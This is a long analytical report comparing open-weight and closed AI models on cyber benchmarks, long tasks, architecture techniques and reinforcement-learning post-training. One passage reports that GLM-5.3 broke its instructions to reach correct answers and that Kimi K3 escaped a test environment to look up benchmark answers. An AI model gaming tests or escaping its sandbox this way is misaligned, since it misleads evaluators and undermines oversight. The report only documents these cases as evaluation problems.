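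Claims that GLM-5.3 had overtaken the closed leaders rest on a single benchmark. Z.ai said the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported weaker results than Western models on other security and coding tests. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several benchmarks, and that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

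Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did better still. AISI tested it on three new ranges with stronger defences and reported on 8 December that it was about level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest range. The lag from June to the release of the weights was between four and just over five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Open developers had thus kept pace with an unusually fast-moving leader, at least in this field.

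### Removed skills, hidden ability and cheating

K3.1 Pro reached that level even though Moonshot had deliberately made it worse at hacking. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

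Moonshot measured the effect of cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by also training a version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open rival, solved 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above it to below it.

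AISI could test only the released model, so its result probably understates what Moonshot can build. The cuts also lowered the score by less than ten points, while the additional post-training had raised it by 57. Moonshot's test is private, but AISI's ranges also support a large improvement between July and October on the same base model. A developer that can do this in three months has considerable room to improve after closed frontier development stops, though we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from studying closed models.

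Tests can also understate a model's ability. AISI says its results probably understate open models slightly, because it did not adapt its set-up to each of them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out the answer format that Z.ai recommends. Poor set-ups can lower closed models' scores too, but testers have usually had more practice with those models.

Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by breaking its instructions. Constantin adds that K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Keeping tasks secret from developers does not prevent this if the model can reach the answers during the test. To catch it, someone has to read the records of the runs, which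 is slow.

### Long and open-ended work

METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can handle. It should be the best available measure of whether open models fall further behind on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each task six times, and its staff review suspected cheating by hand.

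The open models METR has measured were well behind the frontier. DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of independent work as frontier models from late 2024, according to an earlier METR evaluation. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. GPT-5 ranked just one place above K2 Thinking on Artificial Analysis' general index that month, but its time horizon was more than twice as long, at two hours and 17 minutes.

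One objection is that open models are cheap enough to try again. A LessWrong post, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, calculates that two runs would let most Chinese models match their American rivals on METR's tasks. If each run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two runs with a 50% success rate would give a 75% chance of at least one success only if the runs were independent, and in METR's data they don't appear to be. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second run would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt was right, which is easy for a program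 with automatic tests and much harder for a research idea.

METR's results for open models end with K2 Thinking, so they miss the large improvements of 2026. Its current tasks are also too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. More recent evidence is mixed. Clark's *Import AI 452* reports that a study of cyber time horizons found Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind closed models. Two other results are evidence against a longer lag on long work. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. On AISI's new ranges, K3.1 Pro's lag was at most about a month longer than GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks.

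The extra delay on long tasks was real in 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it may have shrunk since. The delay matters for a slowdown because open developers working at half their former speed would need 16 months to make up the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AI research is harder to test than any of this. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they may not know for months whether the answers were useful. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR reports that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. None of these tests compares open and closed models on this kind of research. A large gap between them would also affect s, the speed of open progress after a stop, because developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Open developers could make up part of the difference by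 paying for closed models, as long as the closed laboratories kept selling access.

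## Techniques first published with open releases

Since 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team have published a series of new techniques alongside their models, and other developers have adopted many of them. This record helps show whether the developers could have worked out their methods themselves, which benchmarks and government tests can't show because they measure finished models.

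Open-weight developers have a strong claim to publishing techniques first, a partial claim to inventing them and hardly any claim to raising the frontier. Publishing a technique first is a weaker achievement than inventing it. A university group may have described the idea earlier on a small model, or a closed laboratory may have used it for years without telling anyone. An invention raises the frontier only if it goes into a model that can do more than any earlier model.

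### Compressing the attention cache

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a transformer consists mainly of attention, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. For attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to better matches. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

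The model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. With long documents the cache becomes enormous. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 to shrink it, and used it again in V3 that December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps, which in simplified form are

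c = W₁ × h

k = W₂ × c

v = W₃ × c

Here h is the layer's representation of a token, and the W's are matrices learned in training. The first matrix compresses h into a short list of numbers, c. The other two can rebuild the keys k and values v for all heads from c, so the model needs to cache only c and one small extra key that records the token's position.

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Its compressed list has 512 numbers and its position key 64. The cache per token and layer is therefore

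without compression: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 values

with compression: 512 + 64 = 576 values

That is 57 times smaller. A text of 128,000 tokens would need 512 gigabytes without compression and 9 gigabytes with it, across 61 layers at two bytes per value. DeepSeek reports that quality remains comparable to that of ordinary attention.

MLA's saving is smaller when compared with the best earlier method, grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023. In that method, several heads share one key and one value. With eight shared pairs, the same layer would cache 2,048 values, about 3.6 times as many as with MLA.

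MLA also has a drawback. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that MLA reduces computation when a model generates text but adds some when it processes a long prompt. This tradeoff suited reasoning models, which generate a lot of text, but it suits coding agents less because they spend much more of their time processing files and tool outputs.

### Many small experts

The feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides each one into smaller networks, the experts, and uses only a few for any one token. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the sparse version of this idea in 2017. DeepSeek's variant, DeepSeekMoE, published in January 2024, has many more experts, each much smaller, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

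For each token, a router in DeepSeek-V3 gives each of 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 and selects the eight with the highest scores. The model then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose eight experts from 256. Choosing one of 32 experts, each eight times as large, would take the same amount of computation but allow only 32 choices.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. The chips holding those experts become a bottleneck, while the other experts learn little. Developers usually dealt with this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the training objective. But the penalty competes with the aim of predicting text, and a strong one makes the model worse.

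DeepSeek-V3 gives each expert a bias instead, and the router picks the eight experts with the highest score plus bias. After every training step, the bias goes down a little for overloaded experts and up a little for underused ones. For example, expert A might score 0.62 and expert B 0.60, with one place left. If A's bias has dropped to −0.03 and B's is zero, the router picks B, by 0.60 to 0.59. The model still weights B's output by its original score, so the bias affects only which experts are chosen. DeepSeek found that this gave better models than relying on the penalty alone, though it kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

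Moonshot's July technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes small-scale experiments on how much compute sparser routing saves. Moonshot kept eight experts active, varied the total number, and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Reaching a given loss took 1.69 times as much compute with 64 experts as with 384, and 1.15 times as much with 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3. K2 therefore has 384 experts. Kimi K3, a year later, uses 16 of 896, and a new method called quantile balancing sets the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, this removes the need to tune the size of the bias adjustments.

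### Training with eight-bit numbers

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers (FP8) take up half the memory, and in theory a chip can multiply them twice as fast, but they cover a narrow range. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers to make the largest one just fit, so a single very large number can shrink the small ones so much that they lose precision or round to zero.

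DeepSeek-V3 limits the damage by scaling small groups of numbers separately, in runs of 128 for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights. DeepSeek also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of FP8 products, and the error reached nearly 2% in one test. So it moved the running totals to higher-precision units after every 128 products. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts that DeepSeek left at the original precision because they are sensitive to rounding, including attention and the expert router.

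DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss of 16-bit versions, which is about as much as it varies by chance. The company then used FP8 to train V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It cites several earlier FP8 experiments by others and claims only to be the first to validate the approach on an extremely large model, though others may have done so earlier without publishing.

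### Making Muon stable

An optimiser is the rule that turns each round of errors into changes to the weights. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon, another optimiser, treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon came from outside the big companies. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), by an American open-weight developer, credits it to a post that Keller Jordan and colleagues put online in 2024.

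Moonshot had already found that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW on the same compute and data. At larger scale, training with Muon became unstable. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, soon passed 1,000. Scores that high can make the loss jump or training fail. Moonshot couldn't apply one known remedy, which normalises every key, because MLA never builds the full keys when the model is in use.

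Its own remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each head after every update. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For a highest score S, the two sets of weights together shrink by the factor

γ = 100 / S

In the simplest case, each set is multiplied by the square root of γ. If the highest score is 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets are halved and the score falls to 100. Heads with normal scores are not rescaled.

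K2's scores hit the limit early in training and settled below it after about 30% of the run. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. For K3 it developed Per-Head Muon, which optimises each attention head independently.

### Reading less and remembering less

MLA makes each cached token smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all earlier ones. DeepSeek's sparse attention, released in September 2025 with an experimental version of V3, cuts the number of comparisons. A small learned component, the indexer, picks the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and full attention runs only on those.

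Moonshot adopted sparse attention in K3.1 Pro. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 24 layers in K3 that use MLA over the entire preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, all 24 use sparse attention instead, which selects at most 2,048 positions for each new token. At the end of a million-token text, that is about one position in 490. The real saving is smaller than this ratio suggests, because the indexer has to scan the earlier tokens, and all of them stay in memory in case a later token needs them. Kimi described K3.1 Pro at launch as K3 with extra post-training, but its architecture also changed. SemiAnalysis had predicted in August that Moonshot would drop MLA in a future model such as K4, and Moonshot made a partial change within three months.

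Linear attention goes further and gives up the growing cache. It stores everything in a matrix S of fixed size, and the simplest version adds each new key and value to it:

S(new) = S(old) + v × kᵀ

Multiplying S by a key should then return the matching value. But the matrix never gets any larger, so old and new entries blur together as the text grows. The delta rule corrects the memory instead of just adding to it:

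S(new) = S(old) − β × (S(old) × k − v) × kᵀ

S(old) × k is what the memory currently returns for the new key. The rule subtracts v, the value it should return, and removes the difference from the memory at a strength set by β. If the key has length 1 and β is 1, the updated memory returns exactly v for that key.

Researchers next added a forgetting factor, which fades the whole memory slightly at each token. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), published in October 2025 and described in *Kimi Linear*, gives each channel of the memory its own factor. A channel that keeps 99% of its content at each token still has 37% after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 90% has almost none. The model can therefore keep some information for a long time and discard the rest quickly.

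A fixed memory is still poor at recalling exact details, so Moonshot follows every three KDA layers with one layer of full attention. Only a quarter of the layers then need a growing cache, which can shrink the cache by up to 75%, according to Moonshot's model card for *Kimi Linear*. Moonshot also reports up to six times faster generation at a million tokens. When two requests begin with the same text, servers save work by reusing the cache, but with KDA this requires storing snapshots of the matrix, which take extra memory. SemiAnalysis notes that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, saves a snapshot about every 32,000 tokens.

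### Gates, residuals and the rest of Kimi K3

The weights in ordinary attention must add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It usually goes to the first few tokens, which is called the attention sink. In May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published a simple fix in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Each head's output passes through a gate, a set of multipliers that the model computes from the current token, and the gate can close when the output isn't useful. The team trained models with and without gates on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the gated models performed better and had no attention sink.

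K3 combines gated MLA with KDA and adds Attention Residuals, which change how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and in a deep model the early contributions are diluted as the total grows. Attention Residuals let each layer weight the earlier parts of the network differently, much as attention weights tokens. Giving every layer access to every earlier layer would require too much traffic between chips, so Moonshot groups the layers into blocks. SemiAnalysis reports a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency, with about 4% training overhead. If that gain doesn't already account for the overhead, the net gain is about 1.2-fold.

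Another component, LatentMoE, compresses data before it reaches the experts. Raschka found it essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Moonshot borrows from American open-weight developers too.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the combined improvement over K2 at about 2.5 times. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the figure measures improvement for a given amount of compute. It includes gains from better training methods and data, but Moonshot does not say how much each part contributed.

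### Who was first

| Technique | First published | Published work it built on | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and shared experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Sparse experts, 2017 | Kimi K2, K2-Horizon |
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Grouped-query attention, 2023 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| FP8 training of a very large model | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Smaller FP8 experiments | Kimi K3, in part, from fine-tuning on |
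| Gated attention | Qwen, May 2025 | Gates in older recurrent networks | Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 |
| Muon with QK-Clip | Moonshot, July 2025 | Muon, 2024 | Kimi K3, in modified form |
| Sparse attention with a learned indexer | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Fixed sparse patterns, 2019 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| KDA | Moonshot, October 2025 | DeltaNet and its gated version | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |

Every technique in the table has a published precursor, and some are very close. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) mixed delta-rule layers with full attention sixteen months before KDA. By July 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) had found a hybrid that beat an ordinary transformer by 1.2 percentage points, though with only 340 million parameters. Songlin Yang, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also co-wrote Kimi Linear. Moonshot's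 real and expensive research contributed a finer forgetting mechanism and the evidence that the design works in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Open-weight developers mostly adopt these techniques from each other. According to Raschka, GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with MLA, sparse attention and a residual design that DeepSeek used in V4. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as using the older gated DeltaNet, again with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. An open-weight developer can adopt a rival's method within months because the rival has published an explanation and working code.

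Google used to supply many of these ideas. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models that, despite the name, don't come from Moonshot. It cites Google researchers for the transformer, grouped-query attention and sparse experts, all published in 2023 or earlier. It cites DeepSeek for small experts and takes the dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3.

Closed laboratories keep most of their recent methods secret. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or architecture. If a closed laboratory has never mentioned a method like MLA, outsiders usually can't tell whether the laboratory invented it earlier, tried it and found something better, or copied it the week DeepSeek published it. So although DeepSeek and Moonshot can prove when they published their methods, nobody can prove that they were the first to invent them.

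Open-weight developers have already worked for several years without access to the leading closed laboratories' newest training methods, except for what leaks out through staff changes and rumour. They could hardly lose much more if those laboratories stopped. Some of the loss would fall on the closed laboratories themselves, since they can read everything DeepSeek publishes.

### Cheaper models or more capable ones

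A sceptic can accept this record and still doubt that open developers could lead. Most of the techniques make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run, while the big new kinds of capability came from closed companies. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out three months before DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for its reasoning model R1, before o1-preview came out, but OpenAI was the first to show how far such training could go.

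Coding agents followed a similar course, starting at closed companies. Kimi K2, which Moonshot built for agent work, solved 65.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, against 72.5% for Claude 4 Opus. A year later, Moonshot was still testing K3 partly inside Claude Code, the coding program Anthropic made for its own models. K3.1 Pro has since come very close to the top. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

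Scarce chips explain some of the emphasis on cost. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. The chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing, so DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Moonshot also trained K2 on H800s and gave it half as many attention heads as V3. Moonshot found that doubling the heads would lower the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2% while increasing computation on long texts by 83%, a tradeoff that a richer company might have accepted.

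But Moonshot says it used Muon because good human-written text is running short. It also had a language model rephrase existing text so that K2 could learn more from the same material. In one test, an early version of K2 answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten rephrased versions. Closed laboratories face the same shortage regardless of how many chips they own.

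The division between cost and capability is also blurrier than the sceptic needs it to be. Raschka regards Attention Residuals as the only new component in K3 that isn't an efficiency measure, yet its benefit is also expressed as compute saved. Almost any improvement in training can be described either way, as the same model for less or a better model for the same money. If e is the efficiency of a developer's methods and C the compute it has, its effective compute is

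E = e × C

A developer limited to 10²⁶ operations that makes its training methods 2.5 times as efficient can train a model that would previously have taken 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reducing the compute needed to run a model also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce huge numbers of long attempts. KDA and sparse attention let a developer generate more of them with the same compute. K3.1 Pro's gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

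While the leaders are running at full speed, published savings do little to close the gap. A closed laboratory with ten times the compute can adopt the same method and remain ten times ahead. If it stops, the sum changes. K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so suppose that an open developer could repeat the 2.5-fold gain every year. Starting with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, it would match the leader's effective compute after

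ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

without a single additional chip. With more chips it would take less time. The estimate rests on Moonshot's own figure, and gains measured on one generation may not recur in the next. It does suggest that efficiency research alone could keep s, the speed of open progress after a stop, well above zero.

It is unclear whether open developers would find the next advance as novel as reasoning models were. Their record so far is poor, but they have had little reason to try. A company with few chips does better to wait a few months and see which of its rivals' expensive ideas work. It could no longer do that if the leaders stopped, and progress might slow while the followers learned to choose their own research directions. Moonshot, at least, has shown some willingness to take risks. It tested KDA in a 48-billion-parameter model, then built K3 around it at almost 60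 times the size, though no closed laboratory had publicly shown that the design would work at that scale.

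## Experiments on improving an existing open model

If nobody released another large base model, developers could still improve the ones they already downloaded. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into the stronger K3.1 Pro in about three months, mainly through extra post-training. How long such gains could continue depends on what post-training adds to a base model and how quickly the returns shrink.

### Learning from answers a computer can mark

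Much of today's post-training uses tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code against tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Nobody has to write solutions by hand, so a developer can have the model attempt huge numbers of tasks.

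DeepSeek's way of learning from these rewards, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

A = (r − m) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the answer's reward, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives these values:

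| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 if all are wrong |

Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each change keeps the process stable. A rare success has a large advantage, and so a large effect. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So a base model that never solves a certain kind of problem can't learn to solve it this way.

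### DeepSeek-R1 and its imitators

DeepSeek gave the best-known early demonstration in January 2025. It applied GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on worked solutions. It rewarded only correct answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of training. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to recheck earlier steps.

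*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75% of the compute used to train the base model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to produce most of a new set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as OpenAI's o1. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an update built on the same base model. It scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, up from 70.0%, and used nearly twice as many tokens per question.

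Other researchers got large gains from very little data. For s1, also from January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. This raised its correct answers on AIME 2024 from 8 to 15. Yixin Ye and colleagues reported 57.1% on the same exam for LIMO, which used 817 examples. These results suggested that a well-trained base model already has much of the necessary ability and mainly needs examples of how to use it. They are weaker evidence about progress independent of closed models, because the reasoning in s1's examples came from Google's Gemini.

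### Whether training adds ability or reliability

Yue and colleagues directly tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The chance of solving a single problem within k attempts is given by the earlier formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a model's test score is the average of this chance over all the problems. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k at a large k, such as 256, shows roughly how many it can solve at all.

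Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 11% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% but cuts the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models given further training solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but fewer with many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During a separate training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

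The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that distillation worked differently. A model trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts.

The replies used longer training and harder problems. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) then reported both outcomes in a single model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a planning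 task that the base rarely got right, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the two models solved 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies. The researchers prove that shifting probability between existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems solved, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't establish that the model has learned a new strategy.

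Chess allows a closer look at what reinforcement learning changes, because a program can check each move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that already ranked near the top. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often.

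The loss of range therefore seems to be a common side effect of training, not an inevitable one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher helps the model with problems at the edge of its ability. This is weaker evidence for progress in a world without leaders, since someone has to supply the teacher.

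For most practical purposes, the dispute matters less than it seems. A base model's one correct answer in 256 is of little use unless someone can pick it out. Long tasks also depend heavily on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Training that only made existing skills more dependable could therefore make a nearly useless agent useful.

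### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional reinforcement learning buys. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (C½ / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before training, Rₘₐₓ is the ceiling, C is the compute used, and C½ is the compute that yields half the possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve and is about 2 for the researchers' own recipe. At that value, doubling compute from C½ brings the model to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again brings it to 94%. In their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

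The performance ceiling depends partly on the method. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one set-up. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it, though the model improved more slowly at first. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger base model, had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

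A model that has stopped improving may only need a better training method. ProRL's model levelled off after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted its progress by increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 1.6% with 16 attempts and about 40% with 512. The model's average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 63.03, compared with 62.02 when training continued with the old method. The 1.3-point gain took 174 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours.

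Each of these curves also describes one base model and one collection of problems. Cheng and colleagues extended two of their runs to almost twice the original compute. The run on mathematics alone kept improving at a steady rate with each doubling of compute, but the run on mathematics and programming began to flatten. A developer that runs out of gains on one kind of task can add another kind.

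The quality of the base model remains the most important limit. Shen and colleagues found that how well a chess model predicted human games before reinforcement learning correlated closely with how well it solved puzzles afterwards. Models trained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The same pattern held for a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

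In their results for the smallest chess model in this comparison, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If anything similar holds for large language models, R1-Zero's base model could have been improved much further with more reinforcement learning. Developers who could no longer train new base models would eventually put well over the best share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and each further gain would take more compute than the same gain from a better base model.

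### Real models built on one base

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the best recent case because outside testers ran the same tests on it and its predecessor, Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3 as available from 16 July 2026, and K3.1 Pro followed 99 days later. The table below gives both models' scores from Artificial Analysis, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It also includes two coding models that Cursor, whose coding tool is now called Grok Build, made from an older Kimi base.

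| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 47% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
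| Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |

K3.1 Pro improved greatly at carrying out tasks but only slightly on questions that require deep knowledge or difficult scientific reasoning. This fits the view that post-training mainly makes existing skills reliable. The jump on Terminal-Bench probably exaggerates the improvement in coding, since Kimi reports a rise only from 55.95% to 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects. The switch to sparse attention also means the base wasn't strictly frozen.

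Cursor's models show that a company can keep improving a base model built by another. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during reinforcement learning, so Cursor saw no sign of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

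Composer 2.5 came out in May, two months after the report on Composer 2 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*). It used the same Kimi weights as its predecessor and, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the same basic recipe. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it matched Claude Opus 4.7 (69.4%) but scored well below GPT-5.5 (82.7%).

Improving an existing open model may now take a lot of compute. The blog Build Fast with AI puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5. If that is right, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. The figure needs better confirmation, but it is far above R1-Zero's 3.75%.

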